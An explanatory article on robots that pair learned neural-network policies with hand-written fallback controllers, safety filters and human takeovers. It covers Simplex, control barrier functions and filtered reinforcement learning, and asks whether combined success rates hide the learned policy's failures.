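# Hand-written fallback controllers and learned robot policies: do they add reliability or hide failures?

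## How learned policies and hand-written control are combined

Many robots combine a *learned policy*, usually a neural network tuned automatically by trial and error, with control modes that engineers wrote by hand. In a common arrangement, the learned policy moves the robot most of the time, and a hand-written *fallback controller* takes over when a rule detects trouble. Some robots can also call on a human operator. Engineers use such combinations in walking robots, robot arms, road vehicles and aircraft.

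The combined system often succeeds more frequently than the learned policy would alone, or fails with less damage. Its success rate therefore doesn't reliably show how good the policy is. Some people think testers should judge the whole system, because that is what operates in the factory or on the street. Others think the fallback hides the policy's failures, which surface later when the fallback is missing or fails too.

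### States, actions and policies

A robot's *state* includes the positions and speeds of its joints and the locations of nearby objects at one moment. An *action* is the next command to its motors. A *policy* is a rule that takes the state and returns an action, written a = π(s). Robots seldom have access to the full state, so they work from sensor readings instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to plug memory cards and cables into a computer motherboard. Their policies take in camera images and readings of the arm's position, speed and force, and return a motion command for the gripper.

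In *reinforcement learning*, the designer specifies a *reward*, a number that scores what happened, instead of writing the rule itself. An algorithm then adjusts the network to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Luo and colleagues used a very simple reward: 1 when an image classifier recognised the finished task and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements in some tasks. A robot that starts from nothing will rarely earn the 1 by chance. When they withheld all human demonstrations and corrections on three tasks, the success rate was 0% on each. This is one reason engineers add other sources of control.

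Another reason is that training shapes the network's behaviour only around the states it encounters there. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) started a publicly available reaching policy for a Kinova robot arm from the manufacturer's default pose instead of the one used in training. The policy drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's hardware shut itself down.

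Legged robots are harder to control because the ground affects how they move. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* that sand, ice or freezing rain changes how the body responds to the same command. Much of the training takes place in simulators, which add errors of their own. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the official computer model of their humanoid, a Unitree H1, differed from the real robot's mass by more than 8 kg. Engineers try to make policies more robust by randomly varying friction and delays during training. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) ran a policy trained this way on a real four-legged robot, with a different target walking speed from the one used in the simulator, and it failed to keep the robot within its safety limits. Many policies do cope with new conditions, but good results in training don't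 guarantee that they will, and neural networks are often too complex for a proof, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) observe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

### Who decides the next action

The most familiar way to combine learned and hand-written control is switching, as in Mao and colleagues' robot. Its engineers define a safe region by setting limits on quantities such as body height and forward speed, then shrink every limit by the same factor to define a smaller region inside it. The learned policy decides every action while the robot stays in the inner region. When the robot's state reaches the inner boundary, a rule called the *trigger* passes control to a fallback controller computed from a physical model of the robot. The fallback decides every action for a set number of steps, which should be enough to bring the robot back inside, and then the policy resumes.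 The gap between the two boundaries allows for delays in the computers, communication links and motors.

Designs differ in how long the fallback keeps control. In *RESETTLE* (2026), the recovery controller runs for one control step, then the robot takes a new observation and the policy resumes control. A fallback can also be learned. *SAC-Loco* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with two learned policies, one for ordinary walking and one for avoiding falls. Another network, trained on records of which rescues worked in simulation, triggers the fall-avoidance policy.

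Switching hands over the whole action, whereas a *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes it only as far as safety requires. Muraccioli and colleagues run such a filter on the Kinova arm a thousand times a second, ten times as often as the policy. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the policy's proposal that respects the limits on joint position, speed, torque and collision. If the proposal already respects them, the filter should leave it unchanged, so the policy alone determines the action. Otherwise the action depends on both. Starting from the pose that had led to the shutdown, the filtered arm stayed within its limits. On the real H1 humanoid, the filter cut limit violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second.

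In *residual learning* there is no handover at all. The robot adds the output of a hand-written controller to a learned correction and executes the sum. Two groups proposed the idea independently in 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write it as

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s),

where π is the existing controller, f_θ is the network and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. They set the last layer of the network to zero at the start, so that the system begins as an exact copy of the hand-written controller and departs from it only as learning proceeds. One of their simulated robots drags an object towards itself with a hook. The hand-written controller does this perfectly with a plain block on a flat table and often fails with odd-shaped objects on a bumpy one, which leaves the network something to correct.

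In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a real arm that had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks. With the standing blocks straight, the hand-written controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and combined with the learned network. The experimenters then randomly turned each block 20 degrees in either direction or left it straight. The hand-written controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the combination in 15 of 20, after about three hours of training in which it learned to nudge the blocks into line. Each of the combination's actions includes the hand-written controller's output and the network's correction to it, so it makes little sense to ask how this network would do on its own. Johannink and colleagues also trained a separate network without the hand-written controller, which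 learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

Engineers can also divide a task by phase. Luo and colleagues trained separate policies for four steps of the motherboard assembly and joined them with scripted motions. Control switches in a preset order, with a script moving the robot between steps and a learned policy controlling it within each step. They assembled an IKEA shelf in the same way and succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, with up to two attempts allowed at each learned step. The scripts also keep the policies from facing unfamiliar situations, because they bring the gripper to roughly the area where the next policy was trained (for the shelf, the experimenters varied the scripted grasp by a centimetre in each direction).

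*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual roles by using a learned policy as the fallback for hand-written controllers. The robot runs these controllers in a fixed order to reach an object, pick it up, carry it and place it. A hand-designed detector checks for failures such as excessive force at the gripper, and when it finds one, the learned policy takes over. The policy can make small moves, 2 cm or a quarter turn at a time, or switch to one of the hand-written controllers, after which the rest of the sequence runs to the end. The training reward is 1 if the task then succeeds and 0 if it does not, so the policy learns where to resume the sequence as well as how to recover.

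In simulation, adding the learned policy raised the success rate from 70% to 90% for moving a small loaf of bread between bins, from 51% to 83% for placing a box on a shelf, and from 38% to 57% when the shelf was cluttered. The policy also used the placing controller in a way its designers had not planned. When a box had slipped in the gripper, the policy moved it deep into the shelf before calling that controller, so that the back wall pushed the box straight. On a real arm, after the experimenters deliberately caused failures, the robot recovered in 5 of 5 trials with a box, 5 of 5 with a mustard bottle and 4 of 5 with a can. The learned policy is the fallback here, and the scripts account for most of the 90% success rate in the bread task, since they reach 70% without it.

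Finally, a person can decide when to override the policy. While Luo and colleagues' policies trained, an operator watched the arm and took over with a hand-held controller whenever the policy seemed stuck or headed for a state it could not escape. The operator's actions replaced the policy's for as many steps as the operator wished. Other robots use a rule to decide when to ask for help. The rule in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compares the estimated gain from asking with a break-even value. In its first trials, the estimated gain was negative at all ten decision points, so the robot never asked.

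### Kinds of takeover

A *takeover* is any moment when something other than the learned policy decides the action. In a scripted takeover, the robot follows a response that engineers fixed in advance. The response starts within a fraction of a second and needs no human attention, but it can handle only problems the engineers foresaw, at least in outline. In a human takeover, a person adds skill and understanding that the robot's software may lack. When an operator steers a cable into its clip, for example, the policy and the engineers' code contribute little to that success.

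Automatic systems can also take over from people. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The F-16 went into a dive. Its ground-collision system, which was not designed to fly the rest of the mission, rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the pilot and the aircraft.

Many robot fallbacks have the same limit. Some takeovers only stop the robot safely, like the shutdown of the Kinova arm, and the run then counts as a task failure even if the protection worked well. Other takeovers can complete the task. On a simulated outdoor course with uneven ground and ice, Mao and colleagues' fallback controller reached all four waypoints in 55.5 seconds on its own and in 45.3 seconds together with the learned policy. Both runs count as successes, so success on that course doesn't show whether the policy was needed. The policy's contribution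 was a faster run that used less energy.

A filter can also change how a robot fails without making it fail less. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded a simulated H1 to walk faster than it could manage. The unfiltered policy broke joint or collision limits, which ended the run after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the better of two filter versions, the robot broke no limits and the median run lasted 3.10 seconds, but every run ended in a fall. When the experimenters let the unfiltered robot continue after breaking a limit, it stayed up for about as long as the filtered one.

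### Three rates

The *combined system* is the policy, the trigger and the fallback running together, and the *combined success rate* is the share of runs in which it completes the task. Demonstrations and papers usually give this number. The *policy-alone success rate* is the share of runs that the learned policy would complete with every takeover disabled. Observing it directly requires disabling the takeovers. Mao and colleagues switched off their fallback in the 1st and 20th training episodes to see how the policy behaved without it, and *RESETTLE* compares identical policies with and without the recovery controller, over 20 trials per task. Nobody may be willing to run that test with a heavy robot near people.

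The *takeover rate* is how often takeovers occur, and it is hard to interpret unless the report says whether it is measured per run, hour, kilometre or control step. Suppose one operator corrects the arm ten times during a 50-second run, for half a second each time, while another takes over once, for the last five seconds, and finishes the task by hand. The first operator has ten takeovers per run and the second has one, but both control the arm for 10% of the control steps. Neither figure shows that the second operator, unlike the first, completed the task.

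Luo and colleagues report the share of time steps under human control, averaged over 20 episodes. For their own method, this share fell to zero by the end of training, so the policy was then succeeding without human help. For a method they trained for comparison, people kept intervening and were often responsible for the success. Luo and colleagues warn that this policy's true success rate is probably lower than the plotted rate.

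### How much a few trials can show

Trials on real robots are slow, and published success rates often rest on a few dozen runs or fewer. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 17 of 19. The observed rate is 89%, but a robot with a true rate of 80% could easily have a lucky day and produce the same count. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. One common version, the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets out for its own trials, has the endpoints

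$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of trials, p̂ the observed rate and z = 1.96. For 17 successes in 19 trials the centre is 82.8% and the half-width 14.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 97%. A robot that fails one time in three is just outside it, and one that fails one time in thirty is just inside.

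By the same formula, Johannink and colleagues' 15 of 20 gives an interval of 53% to 89%, and the hand-written controller's 2 of 20 gives 3% to 30%. These intervals are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The 4 of 5 recoveries with a can give 38% to 96%, which rules out very little. More trials narrow the interval slowly. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and about 10 points after 100.

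The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. It accounts only for chance variation, not for who was in control. *Practice Is Not Free* compares two rules for robot practice, with success rates of 78.7% and 65.6% and widely overlapping intervals. Human time per success was 2.3 seconds under one rule and 10.4 seconds under the other, a difference that the success rates do not show. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers report other measures and describe failures alongside the success rate, which remains the dominant measure in the field.

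A high combined success rate does not show how often the learned policy succeeds on its own. A policy that completed 17 of 19 runs unaided has the same combined rate, with the same uncertainty interval, as one that also completed 17 of 19 but needed an operator to rescue it in eight of those 17.

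## The case for judging the combined system

A robot's motors receive one command at a time, and that command affects people nearby in the same way whichever component computed it. *Runtime assurance*, the practice of checking a controller's commands while the machine operates and overriding the unsafe ones, starts from this fact. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the desired command, which the main controller proposes, from the actual command, which the machine executes. Only the actual command can cause a collision. If a policy proposes driving into a wall and a filter substitutes braking, a tester who scores the run as a crash is wrong, because the robot never hit the wall.

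Learned controllers are also hard to verify by testing alone. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. If a controller runs for n hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that it meets the aviation standard would therefore take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight, and engineers would have to start again each time they retrained the network. A component that only checks commands is generally easier to verify than the network. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying it gets no harder when the main controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work when that controller changes.

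Testing a policy alone can also make a robot look better than it is. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots built around large pretrained networks. Information passes from sensors through perception and planning to the motors, and some of it can get lost or distorted at each boundary. A robot may therefore behave badly even if its network has an excellent benchmark score. The researchers argue for a shift from "model-centric evaluation" to "system-level assurance". They also propose a safety layer to supervise the networks during operation, using a basic design that is much older than the networks themselves.

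### The Simplex architecture, step by step

Lui Sha and co-workers devised that design, the *Simplex architecture*, for engineers who have one controller that performs well but can't be verified and a cruder one that can. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the unverified controller. In one example, a simulated rover has to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. A learned policy sets its acceleration ten times a second. The fallback controller brakes to a stop, picks a random direction that looks clear, turns and drives off.

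Before the rover moves, the engineers work out the *recoverable region* R, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. No state in R is unsafe, and from any state in R the fallback's action leads to another state in R:

$$R \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R$$

Here U is the set of unsafe states, β(s) is the fallback's action in state s, and f gives the next state. It isn't enough for a state to be free of trouble now, because failure may already be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

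The rover brakes from speed v in a distance of v²/2a, where a is its strongest deceleration, 1.6 m/s². At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, that distance is 0.2 m. The engineers want the rover to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and they add 1 cm to allow for anything that juts into the gaps between its 32 distance sensors. The rover is therefore recoverable at top speed if its shortest sensor reading is at least 0.41 m, and at half speed if that reading is at least 0.26 m.

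At every step, the policy proposes a command, and the trigger (the "decision module" in Simplex terms) simulates the rover for one step to predict the resulting state. The rover executes the command only if that state is inside R. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The safety proof starts with the rover in the recoverable region. Either the policy's command keeps it there, or the trigger hands control to the fallback, whose command keeps it there by definition. The rover therefore never leaves the region and never reaches an unsafe state. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it would also hold for a policy that picked commands at random.

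In the original design, the fallback then kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. This is safe, but a rover with such a crude fallback may take a long time to finish its task. Phan and colleagues added a rule that returns control to the policy once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for several steps at top speed before the trigger could fire again. Without this margin, control might flip back and forth at the boundary. In their other examples, the trigger simulates the policy several steps ahead and returns control if none of its commands would cause another takeover. Neither rule affects the safety proof, because the one-step check applies again as soon as the policy regains control.

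The experimenters ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The scripted fallback took over in 456 of those runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds per affected run. While the fallback drove, the network kept proposing commands, and a training algorithm used these proposals to improve it, with a large penalty for any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. Before and after this retraining, the experimenters tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the network proposed such a command. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 to 8.

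A second experiment applied the same method to a simulated artificial pancreas, whose fallback turns off the insulin pump. The deliberately undertrained network triggered a takeover in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In both examples, the fallback protected the system and produced a record of the policy's mistakes. This partly answers the complaint that fallbacks hide mistakes, but only if someone keeps the record and uses it.

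### When the fallback is unverified too

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers can prove safe, and for many machines nobody knows how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking plans instead of controllers. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a plan that ends somewhere the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside. The trigger simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the trigger stores it and the machine executes its first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine executes the next command from the last plan that passed.

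If the machine starts with a safe plan and the trigger never accepts an unsafe one, a safe plan is always stored, so safety no longer depends on either controller. A trigger that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about *transparency*. It shows that the main controller's command goes through at every step if that controller always proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the trigger accepts every safe plan.

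Their main test spaces simulated F-16s around a circle, all heading for the opposite side. The fallback uses neural networks that other researchers had compressed from a collision-avoidance system analysed mostly for pairs of aircraft. When three aircraft used the networks without plan checking, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With plan checking and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the unchecked system produced a collision, while the checked one kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

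Plan checking can also make a system less intrusive. With four aircraft, the system was safe with or without plan checking, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. With plan checking, the aircraft flew much straighter and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

The proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, which matters when the margin is as small as the half foot in the 15-aircraft test. In these simulations, the equations used to check a plan also described how the aircraft flew. A real aircraft would deviate from them, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the deviation is significant. Engineers can allow for bounded errors by computing every state the machine might reach instead of a single predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated ground robots with imprecise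 sensors, and each check took about 1.5 milliseconds, but they had to choose the maximum error in advance.

### The smallest safe change

A Simplex takeover discards the policy's whole command, even if only one part of it was dangerous, while a safety filter keeps as much of it as it can. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x,u) \in C_S$$

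where x is the current state, u_des the desired command, u_act the actual command, F(x, u) the next state, and C_S the safe set.

The safe set is often hard to compute, so many filters use a stricter condition that limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. Suppose a cart executes speed commands directly and must stay at least 0.2 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, it has h = d − 0.2 to spare. A filter based on a *control barrier function* requires that h shrink no faster than αh, where the engineer chooses α, so the cart may approach the wall no faster than α(d − 0.2). With α = 2 per second and the cart 0.5 m from the wall, the limit is 0.6 m/s. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces 0.8 m/s to 0.6 m/s. The limit falls smoothly to zero as the cart nears the 0.2 m boundary.

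The drawback of this smoothness is that the filter slowed the cart before it needed to. At 0.8 m/s, the cart would still have been 0.42 m from the wall a tenth of a second later, with plenty of room to stop. If a filter does this thousands of times during training, the policy might learn to do the task more timidly than safety requires. Many researchers have assumed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

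### A theorem about learning behind a filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that it is avoidable in principle. They start with a set of failure states that the robot must never enter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy could keep the robot safe forever. An action is safe in state s if every state that could follow it is also in Ω*. Ω* is generally larger than the region used in Simplex, which depends on what one particular fallback controller can do.

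A *perfect filter* φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second property makes the filter "least restrictive", and the barrier filter on the cart lacks it. Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. In this *filtered decision process*, the policy proposes an action a in state s, the next state depends on the filtered action φ(s, a), and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). For the learning algorithm, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which no action is catastrophic.

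The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change, that every training run starts inside Ω*, that the rewards are bounded, and that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that the rules governing motion and reward stay the same over time. Under these assumptions the robot stays safe throughout training, whichever learning algorithm the engineers use. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges here, given its usual conditions, such as enough exploration. Finally, suppose the learned policy's expected return in the filtered process is within ε of the best achievable there. The policy and filter together are then within ε of the best safe policy:

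$$V^{\text{exec}}(s) \ge V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega^*$$

V^exec is the expected return of the actions the robot executes, and V*_safe is the highest return any policy could achieve without ever risking failure.

The core of the proof is one equation. For any estimate V of the value of future states,

$$\max_{a \in A}\,\big\{ r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}$$

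Suppose one policy may propose any action and a perfect filter corrects it, while another policy may choose only from the safe actions. The maximum value over the available actions is the same in both cases, because the filter can return every safe action and no others. Repeating this calculation until the value function V stops changing gives the best achievable return, so both policies have the same best return.

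This result is very favourable for someone deciding what to test. Engineers can build the filter once and train any number of policies behind it without losing performance in the long run. But perfect filters are rare, and standard exact methods for computing Ω* become impractical beyond about six state dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that block some safe actions, and it gives no estimate of how long training will take.

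Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a safe-learning benchmark. In one task the car drives to a goal while avoiding pillars and walls, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square enclosure. One filter accepts a proposed action only if a simulated fallback could then bring the car nearly to a stop within 100 steps without a collision. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in either task across five training runs with different random seeds. A second filter, which uses a neural network to estimate whether the state is safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods they trained for comparison.

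The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the filter that simulates a stop led to faster learning and a clearly higher final return. A plausible reason is that high rewards in that task come from driving fast near the walls, and an unfiltered learner wastes much of its training on crashes. These results agree with the theorem, but it doesn't strictly cover them because neither filter was perfect. The car was also simulated, which makes looking ahead in simulation much easier than it would be with a real car.

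### A guarantee of reaching the goal

The safety theorems above don't require a robot to finish its task, so a rover that never moves satisfies all of them. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) address the risk that a learned policy may earn high rewards but never finish the task. They assume engineers already have a fallback that reliably reaches the goal, perhaps slowly or wastefully, and they want the learned policy to improve on it without losing that reliability.

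Their trigger uses the *critic*, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. The wrapper stores a reference value v†, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step t, the policy acts if

$$\hat{v}(s_t) \ge v^{\dagger} + \nu$$

where v̂ is the critic's estimate and ν is a fixed threshold. The wrapper then replaces v† with the new estimate. In plain terms, the policy gets to act when the robot's prospects have clearly improved on the best so far. If they haven't, the policy may still act with a probability ρₜ that shrinks over time. Otherwise the fallback acts, as it always does once the robot is at the goal.

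Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback, started anywhere, eventually converges on the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, then so does the combination. They cap the critic's output, so v† can rise by ν only a finite number of times. The probabilities ρₜ have a finite sum, so random approvals also stop eventually. After the last approval, the fallback controls every action and converges on the goal with at least that probability. The guarantee comes entirely from the fallback and holds however bad the policy is.

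The rewards show the policy's contribution. The table gives results for three simulated tasks, using well-trained policies and the second most cautious of six settings. Each cell in the middle three columns gives the average return (closer to zero is better) and the percentage of 100 runs that ended at the goal.

| Task | Policy alone | Fallback alone | Combined | Steps under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
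| Balancing a pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | 85% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | 85% |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | 83% |

The combination did better than either part in all three tasks, although its lead over the policy alone in the cart task was not statistically significant. In the fourth task, a mobile robot could collect a moving treasure on its way to the goal. Its average return was 33 with the wrapper and −30 with the fallback alone. Across the four tasks and six settings, the combination earned significantly more than the fallback in 23 of 24 comparisons. At the most cautious setting, the robot still reached the goal in every run even with random errors 200 times the size of the threshold added to the critic, though adding errors lowered the return in two tasks.

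With poorly trained policies, the combination beat the fallback in one comparison, did worse in 15 and showed no significant difference in eight. The underwater vehicle still reached its goal in every run at the setting used in the table, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

The theorem guarantees only that the robot will reach the goal eventually. At a setting that trusts the policy more, the treasure-collecting robot earned 34 on average but was at the goal at the end of only 6% of its runs. The theorem still applied, but the runs ended after 1,000 steps, before the fallback had been in control for long enough. Malaniya and colleagues stress that the wrapper does nothing to prevent collisions, and they haven't yet tried it on a physical robot.

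### Measuring the policy, the controller and the mixture

Physical tests of this kind go back several years. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, blend the two sources of control according to how certain each one is. They train ten policies and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. If the policies' combined proposal has mean μ_π and standard deviation σ_π, and the hand-written controller's has μ_ψ and σ_ψ, the mean of the blended action is

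$$\mu = w\,\mu_\pi + (1 - w)\,\mu_\psi, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\psi^2}{\sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_\psi^2}$$

The policies' weight w is close to one when they are much more certain than the controller and close to zero when they are much less certain.

Suppose the policies propose driving at 0.8 m/s and the controller proposes 0.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a familiar corridor, the policies agree closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the blended speed is 0.74 m/s. In an unfamiliar corridor, their standard deviation rises to 0.9 and the blended speed drops to 0.26 m/s. The controller's influence grows gradually as the policies disagree more, without a distinct moment of takeover.

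Rana and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, then tested the policy, the controller and a mixture of the two separately on real robots. In one test, a wheeled robot had to drive two routes through a cluttered office. The policy alone collided on both. The controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, often hesitating between obstacles. The mixture took 135 and 117 seconds. A tester who had looked only at the policy would have rejected the mixture, even though it finished both routes in less than half the controller's time.

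They also had a robot arm reach for points throughout its workspace while keeping its joints in positions that leave it free to move in any direction. They measured the controller, the policy and the mixture separately, which was necessary to see what each part was doing. The controller succeeded in 98.2% of attempts, the policy in 78.6% and the mixture in 98.2%. Adding the policy to the controller did not raise the success rate, but it did improve the quality of the movement, raising the average score for freedom of motion from 0.063 to 0.084.

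No theorem guarantees that blending is safe, and Rana and colleagues describe a case where it could fail. If one source steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right with equal confidence, their average goes straight toward the obstacle.

### Executed actions and proposed actions

The safety and goal-reaching guarantees in this literature apply to the actions a robot executes and reveal very little about the actions its policy proposes. Suppose that at the top of a staircase, one policy proposes stopping, while another proposes driving forward and a perfect filter changes the command to a stop. Both policies earn the same reward in the filtered decision process because the reward depends only on the executed action. They are equally good under Oh and colleagues' theorem, and nothing in the training pushes the second policy to change, so it may come to depend on the filter.

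Mehmood and colleagues' transparency theorem assumes that the main controller always proposes recoverable commands. If it does, and the other two conditions hold, the trigger never overrides it. The theorem gives no way to check whether a particular network meets this assumption.

Simplex's guarantees also depend on accurate sensors, a sound model of the robot's motion and a fallback that performs as its designers calculated. The same wet floor or faulty sensor can make both the policy and the fallback fail. This is one reason to want a policy that seldom needs the fallback, even if the proof would hold for a random policy. Even Hobbs and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of runtime assurance, don't regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

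The proofs also apply to a particular combination of parts. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying a policy with the filter used in its training. If someone copies the policy to a robot without that filter, the theorem no longer covers its safety or return.

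## The case that a fallback hides the policy's failures

Hobbs and colleagues write that a runtime-assurance system guarantees safety "regardless of the chosen primary controller". A perfect safety record is therefore no evidence that the policy is good, because a much worse policy with the same safeguard would have had the same record. Success rates can also hide a poor policy when the fallback can finish the task.

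People in several fields have raised this concern. Critics of robot demonstrations doubt that a video shows what a robot can usually do. Safety engineers such as Philip Koopman, who specialises in self-driving cars, want developers to measure how often backup mechanisms act. Researchers on redundant computers study *fault masking*, in which one part fails but another compensates, so the system keeps working and nobody notices the failure. These critics mostly accept the fallback but object to treating the combined system's results as evidence about the part it protects.

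### The missing factor

Let p be the share of runs with at least one takeover, scripted or human. Let s₀ be the success rate in the runs without a takeover and s₁ the success rate in the runs with one. The combined success rate is then

$$C = (1-p)\,s_0 + p\,s_1$$

Now imagine the same runs with the fallback disabled. The runs without a takeover would have gone exactly as they did. In the others, the policy would have carried on from the moment of the first takeover and completed the task with some average probability q. The policy-alone success rate is therefore

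$$A = (1-p)\,s_0 + p\,q$$

A tester can count everything in these formulas except q, because each takeover ended the policy's attempt before anyone could see how it would turn out. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$C - A = p\,(s_1 - q)$$

The fallback raises the success rate only if it is more likely to complete the task than the policy would have been from the same situation. And since q must lie between 0 and 1,

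$$(1-p)\,s_0 \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-p)\,s_0 + p$$

The distance between these bounds is p, the takeover rate per run.

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs. The fallback doesn't take over in 900 of them, and 891 of those succeed. It takes over in the other 100, and 90 of those succeed. The combined success rate is 98.1%. If q is the fraction of the 100 takeover runs in which the policy would have succeeded alone, the policy's success rate without the fallback is 89.1% plus q times 10%, which could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%.

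| Chance q that the policy would have recovered | Policy-alone success rate | Net effect of the takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% | 90 more successes |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 40 more successes |
| 0.9 | 98.1% | none |
| 1 | 99.1% | 10 fewer successes |

At the lower end, every takeover came when the policy was certain to fail. Alone, the policy would have failed 109 times in 1,000 runs, nearly six times as often as the combined system. At the upper end, every takeover was needless, because the policy would have completed all 100 of those runs. The fallback completed only 90 of them, so the combined system failed 19 times, compared with nine for the policy alone.

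Some takeovers are unnecessary. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, said its test drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution in situations the car could have handled, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A takeover can also contribute to a failure. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman describes an incident in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo robotaxi that a red traffic light was green. The car drove into the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had right of way. That outcome doesn't show whether the car would have waited without the assistant's input.

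Some of the 100 takeovers in the example were probably needless and others necessary. A developer who knows the robot well may have good reasons to put q near one end of its range, but those reasons can't come from the counts, even with more runs of the same kind. With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the combined rate is about 97.1% to 98.8%. A million runs in the same proportions would shrink that interval to almost nothing, but the bounds on the policy's own rate would still be ten percentage points apart. Narrowing those bounds takes different evidence, such as runs with the fallback disabled.

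The combined rate can overestimate a policy when the fallback is good at completing tasks. If the fallback can only stop the robot, every run with a takeover counts as a failure, so s₁ is zero and the combined rate equals the lower bound. In the example, the combined rate would be 89.1%, and the policy alone would do at least as well.

### When the bounds apply

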